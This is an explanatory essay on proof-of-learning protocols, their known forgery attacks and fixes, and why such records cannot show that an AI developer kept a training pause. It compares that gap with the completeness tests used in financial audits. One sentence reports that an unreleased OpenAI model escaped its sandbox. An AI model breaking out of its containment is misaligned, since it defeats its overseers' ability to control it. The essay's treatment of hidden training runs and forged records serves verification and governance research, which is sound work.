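# Why proof-of-learning shows that training was done but not that it was withheld

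## Two questions: was this model trained, and was no other model trained

Proof-of-learning is a record that an AI developer keeps while training a model and later gives to an outsider, who can re-run parts of the training to confirm that the developer did it. Researchers designed it to catch people who claim training they never did. Anyone judging whether developers kept to a pause on AI training has the opposite problem, because they need to know that training did not happen. This problem became practical in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, each announced that they had halted or postponed part of their training.

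### Training and the traces it leaves

An AI model of the current kind is a very large collection of numbers, its weights, which determine what output it gives for any input. Training sets these numbers through a long series of small corrections. At each step the developer's software feeds the model a batch of data, computes a loss (a number for how far the model's predictions fall from the data) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest version of the step is

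W(t+1) = W(t) − η · ∇L(W(t), B(t))

where W(t) stands for the weights after t steps, B(t) for the batch of data, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient (how the loss changes as each weight changes) and η for the size of the step. Each set of weights depends on the one before it, so the final model is the product of the whole chain.

Language models usually go through two kinds of training, both of which change the model's weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks, and the updates favour whatever led to success. Inference means running a model to produce outputs without changing its weights, as when a chatbot answers a customer's question. Many of the chips used for training, called accelerators, can also be used for inference. A developer that pauses training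 will normally keep serving customers, so its machines will stay busy and continue to use electricity.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so training a model with a trillion weights on ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

During a training run, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. They do this mainly so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work, but the checkpoints also record how the training progressed. A developer can commit to a checkpoint or a dataset without disclosing it by running the file through a hash function and publishing the short string that results, called a commitment. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string, and changing a single weight would give a different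 string. Anyone who later receives the file can therefore check whether it is the one the developer committed to.

In the literature on such checks, the prover is the party making a claim about its computation, and the verifier is the party checking it. For a training pause, the prover is the developer, and the verifier might be a government agency or an auditor whom the developer's rivals trust.

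### A paused developer with a second hall

A hypothetical developer declares 100,000 accelerators to a verifier and promises to do no training for 90 days. It freezes its current model and hands over a proof-of-learning for it. The checkpoints match the commitments, and any stretch of training the verifier re-runs gives the stated result. Meanwhile, a second model could be training in the next hall. It could be using some of the 100,000 declared accelerators, with their work reported as serving customers, or accelerators that were never declared.

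The hidden run could be large. An accelerator of Nvidia's H100 generation can plausibly sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If the next hall holds 10,000 of them, a tenth of the declared number, they can perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is about three times the 10^25 FLOP of training compute above which the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

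The example separates two questions:

- Did the developer carry out the training that it says produced the frozen model?
- Did the developer train any other model during the 90 days?

The first question concerns one model, whose checkpoints the verifier has. The second concerns everything the developer's hardware did for three months, including hardware the verifier may not know about. To answer it, the verifier needs completeness, the assurance that a set of declarations leaves nothing out. The proof-of-learning settles the first question but has almost no bearing on the second, since the developer could hand over the same record whether the next hall stood idle or ran constantly. The record also documents training that had finished before the pause began.

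### Who needs the second answer

Competitors have the most immediate need. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September, and that consensus might be difficult to reach. That is unsurprising given how close the competitors are. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduced a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. With gaps that small, a 90-day pause that one company keeps and another breaks could change which of them leads.

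A promise to pause training does little to reassure rivals on its own. A company gains most when everyone else stops and it secretly continues, and its rivals know that. A company that breaks its promise can publish the same announcement and show the same frozen model as one that keeps it, so rivals can't use either as much evidence of who stopped. A company that does stop gives up all the benefits of further training but cannot prove that it stopped, which weakens the case for others to follow.

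Regulators would need the answer to enforce a limit, and other states would need it before they restrained their own developers. Amodei's programme for slowing AI development includes both domestic legislation and coordination between the United States and China, and neither government would be likely to accept a press release from a company in the other country as evidence. The public knows the least, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* opens with the admission that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside AI laboratories.

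Several claims of withheld training are already on record. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”*, wrote that OpenAI disclosed at the end of November that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this had hurt its competitive position. Anyone trying to establish when OpenAI was not training would want to know whether these were one pause or two, and on what day each began and ended.

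On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The commitment applies only to the pretraining of one model and not to the rest of the company's research and development, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) pointed out. Reinforcement learning on an existing model would not break it, although the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) refers to training in general.

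### The pacing proposals of late 2026

These announcements are part of a wider debate about "pacing", which means slowing the most advanced AI development without necessarily stopping it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the most specific technical suggestion on 22 November, when he argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens of a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of about 2, which means it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

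The post's central paragraph, quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the current monitoring of a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but does not claim to know what they will be.

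Eight days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down enough to steer. It outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies with access like that of employees, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors without people in charge), and pacing of the frontier. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As 凤凰网 noted, they did not explain how anyone would enforce such limits.

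Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool, and set out three drawbacks of basing a limit on it. A central difficulty is that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) summarised Anthropic's position that a cap on loss would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

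OpenAI's chart shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training, and a verifier watching only the pretraining loss would have detected almost none of it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much this matters, using open-weight models. Among those that reason at length before answering, scores on a composite capabilities index rose about half as fast at a fixed loss as at the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 per cent. If the result carries over to the closed laboratories, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

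Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because loss is an average per token and companies split text into tokens differently. If two models each have a total loss of 1,000 on a passage, they predict it equally well, but the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token and the one that splits it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.77. Davidmanheim raised this objection because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. The problem looks fixable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set for all the companies.

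The weakness that matters more for judging a pause is that a developer decides which models appear on its loss curve. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reports that OpenAI's curve runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and includes one internal model, all measured on computer code held back from training. If OpenAI had trained another internal model and left it off, the points on the chart would be the same. The curve that Kaplan published has the same weakness, as does the proof-of-learning for the frozen model in the example, which covers only the one run that the developer chose to document. Better test data and a common way of counting tokens would make the published points more accurate but would not show whether any were missing.

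A loss limit therefore depends on either the companies' good faith or competent technical auditors, as Larsen and colleagues concluded, and Pachocki's post does not specify who would judge compliance. Larsen and colleagues worried that companies could game the metric. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z, and its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. They would have auditors read the training algorithms and datasets to catch such tricks, but this helps only with models the auditors know about.

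Outside evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies, under terms that restrict what they can share. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Rivals deciding whether to join a pause would have to take METR's word for much of that evidence.

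In a November proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) start from the hardware instead of a list of models. They propose that each company keep a database accounting for all the computing time it uses, with an entry for every workload, and that an independent auditor verify what the company then discloses. A company training a second model would have to record the work as training, disguise it as something else, or run it on machines outside the database. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat.

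## What a proof-of-learning certifies, and how firmly

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) presents a method designed for two situations in which someone might doubt that a party did its own training. One is an ownership dispute, where a rival obtains a company's model and both companies claim to have trained it. The other is outsourced training, where a model's owner hands part of the work to machines it does not control and wants to know that the updates they return come from real training. In both, the prover wants credit for its work, so it has good reason to keep records and show them.

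The path of a training run depends partly on chance, because the initial weights are random, the data arrive in random order, and the hardware adds small rounding differences. Re-running parts of the training can distinguish the prover, who has a record of this path, from a thief who copied only the final weights.

### What the prover records

The record has four parts:

- checkpoints of the weights, saved every k steps;
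- the indices of the data points that made up each batch;
- a signature of each batch, which is a hash of its data;
- the settings, such as the learning rate, the loss function and the model's architecture.

The prover logs the indices, signatures and settings at every step because they take up little space. Weights take up much more, so the prover saves them only every k steps. A run of E epochs (passes through the training data) with S steps per epoch has T = E·S steps and leaves T/k checkpoints.

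The prover then encrypts the record with the verifier's public key, so that only the verifier can read it, and signs it with its own private key. It publishes the result with a timestamp, for example on a public ledger. Encryption stops a thief from copying the record and submitting it as their own, and the timestamp shows who published first. The prover can keep the data private until someone asks for a check, but by then the signatures have committed it to particular batches, so it cannot invent data to fit the steps the verifier picks. Later work on proof-of-training-data uses the same kind of record to test claims about a model's dataset.

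### What the verifier checks

The verifier first checks the initial weights. Otherwise, a thief could start from the stolen model, train it a little further, record those few steps honestly and claim that the starting weights were a lucky random draw. The prover must say which probability distribution it drew the initial weights from, choosing from a public list of standard ones. The verifier then runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each layer of the network to check whether its weights plausibly came from that distribution. The test is sensitive enough that, in Jia and colleagues' experiments, at least one layer failed after an average of seven training steps in a small network and after a single step in a larger one, when both networks were still barely better than guessing.

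Many models start from the weights of an earlier model instead of random weights. The prover must then also supply a proof-of-learning for the earlier model, and for any model before that, forming a chain of trust. The probability that an honest chain passes is the product of the probabilities that its individual proofs pass. If each proof has a 99 per cent chance of passing, a chain of ten passes about 90 per cent of the time, so the method suits short chains better than long ones.

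Next comes the training. The verifier measures the distance between each pair of consecutive checkpoints, sorts the distances within each epoch and selects the Q largest. For each selected pair it loads the earlier checkpoint W(t), confirms that the data match their signatures and performs the k steps itself, arriving at weights W′(t+k). It accepts the update if

d(W′(t+k), W(t+k)) ≤ δ

where d is a measure of distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. A single failure invalidates the whole record. Jia and colleagues chose the largest updates because honest updates tend to be small, while a forger who joins two unrelated stretches of training leaves a large jump between them.

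The verifier needs a tolerance because two honest runs of the same steps rarely agree exactly. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions changes the last digits, and that order can vary from run to run. Each small difference feeds into the next step. Jia and colleagues proved that if the noise at each step is independent, the number of paths a run could take grows exponentially with its length. Restarting from each checkpoint keeps the error from building up. The verifier has to set the tolerance δ above the largest error that honest re-running produces, and well below the distance between two models trained separately from scratch on the same data.

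### A small example of the costs

ResNet-20, an image classifier, has about 270,000 weights. At four bytes each, a checkpoint takes up 1.08 megabytes. Jia and colleagues trained it for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in all. Storage comes to T/k checkpoints, and a verifier who checks the Q largest updates in each epoch re-runs E·Q·k steps. If the data are private, the prover also has to reveal whatever the verifier needs for the re-runs, which is an expected share of 1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E of the dataset. With Q = 1, the choice of k has these consequences:

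| Steps between checkpoints (k) | Checkpoints | Storage | Steps re-run | Share of training repeated | Share of data revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 200 | 216 MB | 78,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 780 | 842 MB | 20,000 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 7,800 | 8.4 GB | 2,000 | 2.6% | 99% |
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 | 0.3% | 40% |

Saving one checkpoint per epoch adds almost no overhead for the prover, since developers commonly do it anyway, but the verifier then has to repeat the entire run to check one update per epoch. More frequent checkpoints reduce the verifier's computation but take more storage. However often checkpoints are saved, the verifier sees a large part of the training data, which a company with a valuable dataset may not accept.

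### Spoofing and the cost conditions

A record is only worth something as evidence if it is hard to fake. Jia and colleagues assumed a well-equipped attacker who has the final weights, the architecture, the settings and the whole training dataset, and who can alter that dataset. The attacker lacks only the products of chance in the original run, such as the initial weights and the order of the batches. They considered four kinds of spoofing:

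- **Retraining-based:** the attacker reproduces the original record exactly.
- **Stochastic:** the attacker finds a different but valid record that ends in the same weights.
- **Structurally correct:** the attacker produces a record that contains invalid steps and passes anyway.
- **Distillation-based:** the attacker produces a valid record for a slightly altered model that performs as well as the original.

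The protocol is meant to satisfy two conditions on expected cost, in computation and storage:

E[C_V] ≤ E[C_T] ≤ E[C_A]

E[·] is the expected value, and C_V, C_T and C_A are the resources needed to verify the proof, train the model and carry out any attack. The left-hand inequality keeps verification practical, and the first row of the table only just meets it. Security depends on the right-hand inequality. A thief who repeats the whole training from scratch satisfies it and passes the check, but does as much work as the owner did. In an ownership dispute, the timestamp then has to settle who was first.

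If both conditions hold and the verifier is honest, a passed check supports this sentence:

> The prover either reached these final weights by training from the stated starting point, using the recorded data and settings, or did at least as much computation as that training takes.

### The original experiments

Jia and colleagues tested the protocol on ResNet-20 and a larger network, ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These datasets each have 50,000 small training images, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. They measured the error of a re-run as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models, so an error of 1 would mean the re-run had produced an unrelated model.

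For ResNet-20, re-running one step at a time gave an error of 0.001, while repeating all 78,000 steps with the same initial weights and data order gave 0.955. A verifier who repeated the whole run and compared only the final weights could therefore hardly distinguish an honest prover from someone who had not done that run. Deterministic operations, which remove some of the randomness, still left an error of 0.569 over the full run. They also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Using checkpoints saved roughly every epoch gave a lower error without slowing training or reducing accuracy.

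The protocol's designers also tried to cheat it. In tests on a very small network, working backwards from the final weights to a plausible training history took about ten times as many gradient computations as training did. On the larger networks, the starting weights that this method reached failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Joining a short, genuine run to the stolen model left a jump about as large as the distance between unrelated models. With a checkpoint at every step, a verifier who re-ran the largest update in each epoch would find that jump with 200 steps of work, whereas one who picked 200 steps at random would find it once in 390 attempts.

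These results cover only the attacks that the researchers tried. The paper's claim that working backwards always takes at least as much computation as training is a conjecture, not a theorem. Jia and colleagues also noticed that a prover who knew Q could get around the rule of checking the largest updates, and suggested adding some random checks.

### Cheaper than training

Proof-of-learning requires that forging a record take at least as much work as honest training, but this condition failed within the year. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) forged records that passed the check with less work. An honest run in the original experiments takes 78,000 gradient computations. The attack took 31 for each step of the forged record, which could be much shorter than the real one. On CIFAR-10, forged records of a little over 1,000 steps passed, so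 the attack needed about 40 per cent of the computation used in training. On CIFAR-100, it needed about 1,300 steps, or roughly half the computation. A variant that should have needed far less computation ran into memory limits, though it still needed less than the basic version.

The attack by Zhang and colleagues relies on altering the training data, which the original threat model allows. A verifier who knows the true dataset could catch the alterations by comparing it with the attacker's. In many disputes the verifier would not know the true dataset, and the attack also worked when the attacker's images did not overlap with the owner's.

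A year later, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included most of the protocol's inventors, examined the protocol and this attack in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They found that Zhang's attack depended on loose settings, with 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of a tenth of the distance between unrelated models. When they cut both by a factor of ten on CIFAR-100, the attack stopped working. Since the verifier chooses these settings, it could have blocked the attack by asking for more frequent checkpoints.

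Their own attacks were harder to block. The one that needs the least computation takes at most one forward pass (running the model once, without updating it) for each interval between checkpoints. An honest training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so for an interval of 100 steps the forger does at most about a three-hundredth of the honest work. The forged record passed even when the verifier re-ran every update with a tolerance of 0.008.

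Fang and colleagues traced the weakness to three assumptions:

- **Reproducibility.** The protocol assumes that one fixed tolerance can separate hardware noise from cheating. Noise varies over the course of training, and a fixed distance that is small beside one update may be large beside another. The cheapest attack exploits this.
- **Representativeness.** The protocol assumes that if the Q largest updates are valid, so are the others. A prover who knows the selection rule can influence which updates the verifier picks. In a second attack, with Q set to 5, the verifier never selected an invalid update.
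- **Cheapness.** The protocol assumes that knowing the final weights gives no shortcut to a fully valid history. This one has survived so far. In one test, none of the training images, used singly, produced an update that moved the attacker's model closer to the stolen one. Whether a shortcut exists is an open question in the theory of learning.

A better tolerance rule stopped every attack known at the time. In place of a fixed δ, the verifier accepts a re-run only if

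‖g − g′‖ < min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where g is the change in weights on record, g′ is the change that the verifier obtains and ‖·‖ is the length of a change. The permitted error now shrinks with the update. Geometrically, the rule also forces the two changes to point within 60 degrees of each other, which is still a loose requirement. Fang and colleagues could not show that the rule is the best available or that no new attack would get past it. They concluded that nobody can currently prove a check of this kind robust, and recommended relying more on cryptographic commitments to the data and on timestamps.

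A record that passes under the 2021 rules therefore supports a much weaker sentence than its designers intended:

> The prover holds a series of checkpoints that ends in these weights, and each interval the verifier re-ran ended within tolerance of the next checkpoint.

If a proof-of-learning can be forged with little compute, passing verification does not establish that any training took place. This also matters for a pause, because a prover could use a forged proof to account for chip time that went into something else.

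### Making cheating unprofitable

In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) aimed only to make cheating unprofitable in a market where people earn cryptocurrency by training models for others. The prover divides the work into stages and publishes a hash of the weights after each one. Once all the hashes are public, the verifier picks some stages at random and re-runs them. The protocol also fixes the random seed that sets the order of the data, so re-running honest work should give an exact match, and a forger has no tolerance to exploit.

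In the simplest case, with no competing provers and no fine for cheating, a prover who trains a share ρ of the stages honestly expects to earn

u(ρ) = p(ρ)·R − ρ·M

where R is the reward, M is the cost of doing all the training and p(ρ) is the probability of passing. If the verifier re-runs n stages, p(ρ) is roughly ρ^n. Suppose the job has 1,000 stages and the reward is twice the cost. The theorem then asks for 16 checked stages, or 1.6 per cent of the training. An honest prover expects a profit equal to M. One who skips ten stages still has an 85 per cent chance of passing, but its expected profit falls to about 0.71 M. One who skips half the stages will almost certainly fail the check and lose the 0.5 M it spent.

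A small amount of cheating will often go undetected, and the guarantee allows for this. In tests on two image-classification tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that attacks that corrupted every stage never passed. They include the attacks of 2021 and 2022 in this category. Provers who skipped only some stages passed at a rate that depended on the number of checks.

If the checks work so well that nobody cheats, a verifier can save money by approving everything unseen, and then the checks no longer deter anyone. Zhao and colleagues proved that no scheme of rewards can fix this as long as verifiers report only "success" or "fail". They propose that provers plant harmless, secretly marked deviations in some stages (a fifth of the stages in their experiments). Verifiers earn money for finding these deviations, so those who skip the work miss the payments.

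The sentence that this version supports is about motives:

With this reward and this rate of random checks, a prover that cares only about its earnings from the job does best by training every stage as instructed.

A guarantee that relies on making cheating unprofitable on the training job does not cover a prover who has more to gain elsewhere. Someone trying to win ownership of a valuable model, for example, might accept an expected loss on the job itself.

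### Replicating a run exactly

Zhao's protocol works only if the prover's and verifier's machines give the same results, but different kinds of chip normally don't. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, showed how to make them agree. The trainer computes at higher precision than the model needs and rounds after each intermediate operation, which removes most of the small differences between chips. Occasionally a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round it in opposite directions, so the trainer logs which way it rounded such values and the auditor follows the log.

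This method replicated training exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU, both for ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, and for GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million. An exact match removes the need for the tolerance δ, which the forgeries that took the least compute had exploited.

The scheme is "optimistic", meaning that everyone accepts the trainer's result unless an auditor contests it. The auditor repeats the training and compares hashes of the checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, the two parties find the first point of disagreement by repeatedly halving the range of steps that could contain it. For a run of 78,000 steps with a hash at every step, this takes at most 17 comparisons, after which a judge has to re-run only one step. Settling a dispute therefore takes little computation, but finding one requires an auditor with access to all of the run's data and enough hardware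 to repeat the whole run.

If the auditor's copy matches, the resulting sentence is about as strong as a statement about a computation can be:

> The stated program, started from the stated weights and given the stated data in the stated order, produces exactly these final weights.

It leaves open when the trainer ran the program, and how many other programs it ran.

### A zero-knowledge design for frontier models

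All the methods so far require the prover to show its weights and data to somebody. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that, because it lets a verifier check that a statement about secret data is true without seeing the data. The obstacle has been the computation required, which a 2025 estimate put at about 500,000 times that of the training itself. Existing systems also replace the rounded arithmetic of real chips with exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one that took place.

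A design published in June 2026 claims to bring the burden on the trainer down to between 2 and 10 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, achieve this mainly by proving small random samples of the training instead of all of it. The process runs as follows:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a commitment to its training procedure, its dataset and its initial weights.
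2. The auditor picks random items from the dataset. The trainer performs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the committed procedure.
3. During training, the trainer's chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and the trainer publishes the hashes as a chain. A device on the network cables separately hashes the traffic between servers, which gives the auditor evidence that the trainer did not produce itself.
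4. The auditor later selects a step, a set of values within it and some random entries in that set. The trainer re-runs the step and proves that those entries follow from the committed inputs.

If a fraction f of the entries is wrong and the auditor samples n entries, the chance of missing every error is (1 − f)^n. With 4,605 samples, the auditor has a probability of about 10^−20 of missing every error when 1 per cent of the entries are wrong. Detecting errors in 0.1 per cent of the entries with the same reliability takes ten times as many samples.

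That figure applies to values in the steps the auditor chooses to examine, and most steps go unexamined. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 of half a layer's work (its forward or its backward pass), 100 of six layers in a row and 10 of complete steps. A trainer who departed from the procedure in 1 per cent of the steps would escape all ten checks of complete steps about nine times in ten. If the departure showed in both passes of every layer, the trainer would escape the 500 half-layer checks less than 1 per cent of the time.

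The estimated costs are modest for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B (Meta's open-weight model with 405 billion weights) with a training budget of $100 million. The suggested mix of checks comes to about $326,000. Proving one complete step takes around seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and costs about $14,000. Most of the burden on the trainer comes from making the chips' results exactly repeatable, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, depending on sequence length. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured no other large component of the burden, and they measured this one using a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. They estimate that hashing adds another 0.5 to 1.5 per cent.

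Storage is a bigger burden than in the ResNet example. One checkpoint takes up 810 gigabytes, so keeping the weights for the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, and keeping them for all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. A trainer who has not kept everything would have to replay training from an earlier checkpoint to answer a question about an older step, which again depends on exact repeatability.

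The design also lets the trainer commit in advance to a limit on the run, such as a maximum number of FLOP. The proof for each step includes a running total, and the trainer cannot produce a valid proof once the total exceeds the limit. Regulators applying a compute threshold, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would then have better evidence than a company's own figure.

Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. The riskiest problem is that no one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of the gradients, for a complete language model in the arithmetic that chips use. Their first target is a model with one million weights, and if they hit a fundamental obstacle there, they would have to redesign the protocol.

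The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover models that activate only some of their weights for each token, training spread over several data centres, or reinforcement learning. The network device also monitors only traffic between servers, not traffic between chips inside a server.

If the remaining pieces work, the trainer could prove the following without revealing its weights or its data:

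> In each sampled step of this run, the values the auditor checked follow from the committed procedure, weights and data. The run's total declared computation is within the committed limit.

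## Why the same record cannot show that no training happened

Suppose researchers solved all thirteen open problems in the zero-knowledge design, and a developer could hand over a proof-of-learning that nobody could forge. The proof would still concern a single run. It would support this claim, which one example is enough to establish:

> There was a run that produced these weights.

A developer that has paused training makes a different kind of claim:

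> No computation on any machine in this period was training.

Showing that no training happened means ruling out every possible training run, since a single one would disprove the claim. To do that, a verifier needs a list of the developer's machines, information about what each of them did throughout the period, and a way to tell training from other work. A proof-of-learning provides none of these. Jia and colleagues wanted verifiers to be able to check a proof on different hardware from the prover's, and the record does not identify the chips that did the work. Their design also covers only training, so it cannot confirm that a machine was serving customers.

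The developer with the second hall illustrates how little the proof should change a verifier's mind. Say the verifier starts out thinking that the odds are four to one that the developer kept its promise. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(E | promise kept) / P(E | promise broken)

where E is the arrival of a valid proof-of-learning for the frozen model. The developer can supply this proof whether the second hall is idle or busy, so the two probabilities are about the same, their ratio is about 1, and the odds stay at four to one. Making the proof harder to forge does not change the ratio, because this developer has no need to forge anything. It really did train the frozen model.

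A proof-of-learning can, however, help show that a developer broke a pause. If an employee leaked the record of a second model, and its batches included text first published on day 30, some of the training must have happened after that date. A timestamp alone would not be enough, because it shows only that the record existed by a certain day. A record timestamped on day 60 could describe training that ended before the pause began.

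### Four reversals

Proof-of-learning descends from proof-of-work, which, as Jia and colleagues recount, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor introduced as a defence against floods of requests to email and network providers. Anyone who wants a request accepted must first solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. Bitcoin later adopted a version of the idea. Methods in this family let people show that they have done at least a certain amount of work. A pause reverses the problem in four ways:

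| | Ownership dispute or outsourced training | Training pause |
|---|---|---|
| **What a liar does** | Claims training that never happened | Denies training that did happen |
| **What the verifier needs to know about the computation** | A floor: the prover did at least this much | A ceiling: the developer did no more than it declared |
| **What a missing training record means** | It counts against the claimant | An honest developer would have none |
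| **What the claim covers** | One model | One developer and all its machines |

A verifier checks a proof-of-learning for signs that the training history was invented. A developer who secretly trains a model during a pause has a genuine history and keeps it hidden. The checks work only on submitted records, so the verifier can't use them to find the hidden one.

The computation requirements also cannot rule out extra training, because they set only a minimum for the work that a prover must have done. Jia and colleagues define dishonest spoofing as any strategy that takes less computation than the prover used, so someone who did extra computation does not count as an attacker. If the frozen model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a perfect proof shows that the developer did at least that much computation. That would still be true if the developer used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP more for training in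 the second hall. The FLOP limit in the zero-knowledge design applies only to the run that the trainer has committed to, so a developer could stay within that limit and start another run without telling anyone.

In an ownership dispute, a missing training record is informative because someone who stole the model is unlikely to have one. During a pause, a developer who did no training has no records, and one who trained in secret will claim to have none. A verifier who treats the absence of records as suspicious will therefore suspect every honest developer, while accepting it as reassurance would let any dishonest developer pass by hiding its records.

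A promise to pause training covers everything the developer does, including work on rented machines or through a subsidiary, but each proof covers only one model. A developer could have flawless proofs for ten models and still be training an eleventh.

### How auditors test for what is missing

Financial auditors also separate these two questions. In PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard on evidence for audits of US public companies, "existence or occurrence" means that the company's assets and liabilities exist and that its recorded transactions took place. "Completeness" means that the accounts include every transaction and balance they should. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, lists occurrence and completeness separately in its summary of the international standard ISA 315.

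Checking that a record's entries are genuine and checking that none are missing require different tests. Suppose a company's ledger lists 50 unpaid supplier invoices but omits another, for £400,000. An auditor who traces all 50 entries to genuine invoices has shown that the company did not invent any of those debts. However careful the auditor is, this test cannot find the missing invoice, because it starts from the ledger. Another auditor could start from the payments the company made after the end of the year, find one for £400,000, and discover that the ledger has no matching debt.

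*Auditing Standard ASA 500 Audit Evidence*, the AUASB's Australian version of the international standard on audit evidence, calls this the "direction of testing". When the risk is that a company has understated what it owes, testing the recorded debts "would not be relevant". The standard suggests looking instead at later payments, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and records of deliveries that match no invoice. Under the more general rule in a companion standard, the AUASB's ASA 330, auditors test existence by selecting items from the accounts and looking for the evidence behind them, and completeness by selecting items that should be in the accounts and checking whether they are there. The wording of both standards may change, since the international board, the IAASB (2026), proposed revisions in August to the standards they are based on.

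Even trained auditors can fail to look for missing records. ACCA's audit reviewers describe auditors who compared recorded debts with invoices but did not look for unrecorded debts. They suggest watching a client log in to its online bank, which may reveal an account the auditor did not know about. They also criticise auditors who treat an item as low risk because the recorded amount is small, without considering what the company may have left out. A paused developer's recorded training is zero, the smallest amount possible, which leaves the most room for omissions.

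Checking more of the recorded training cannot rule out unrecorded training. The AUASB advises auditors to extend a procedure only if it is relevant to the particular risk. Re-running every step of the frozen model's training, instead of a sample, would be like checking the 50 recorded invoices more thoroughly, which would not reveal an unrecorded one.

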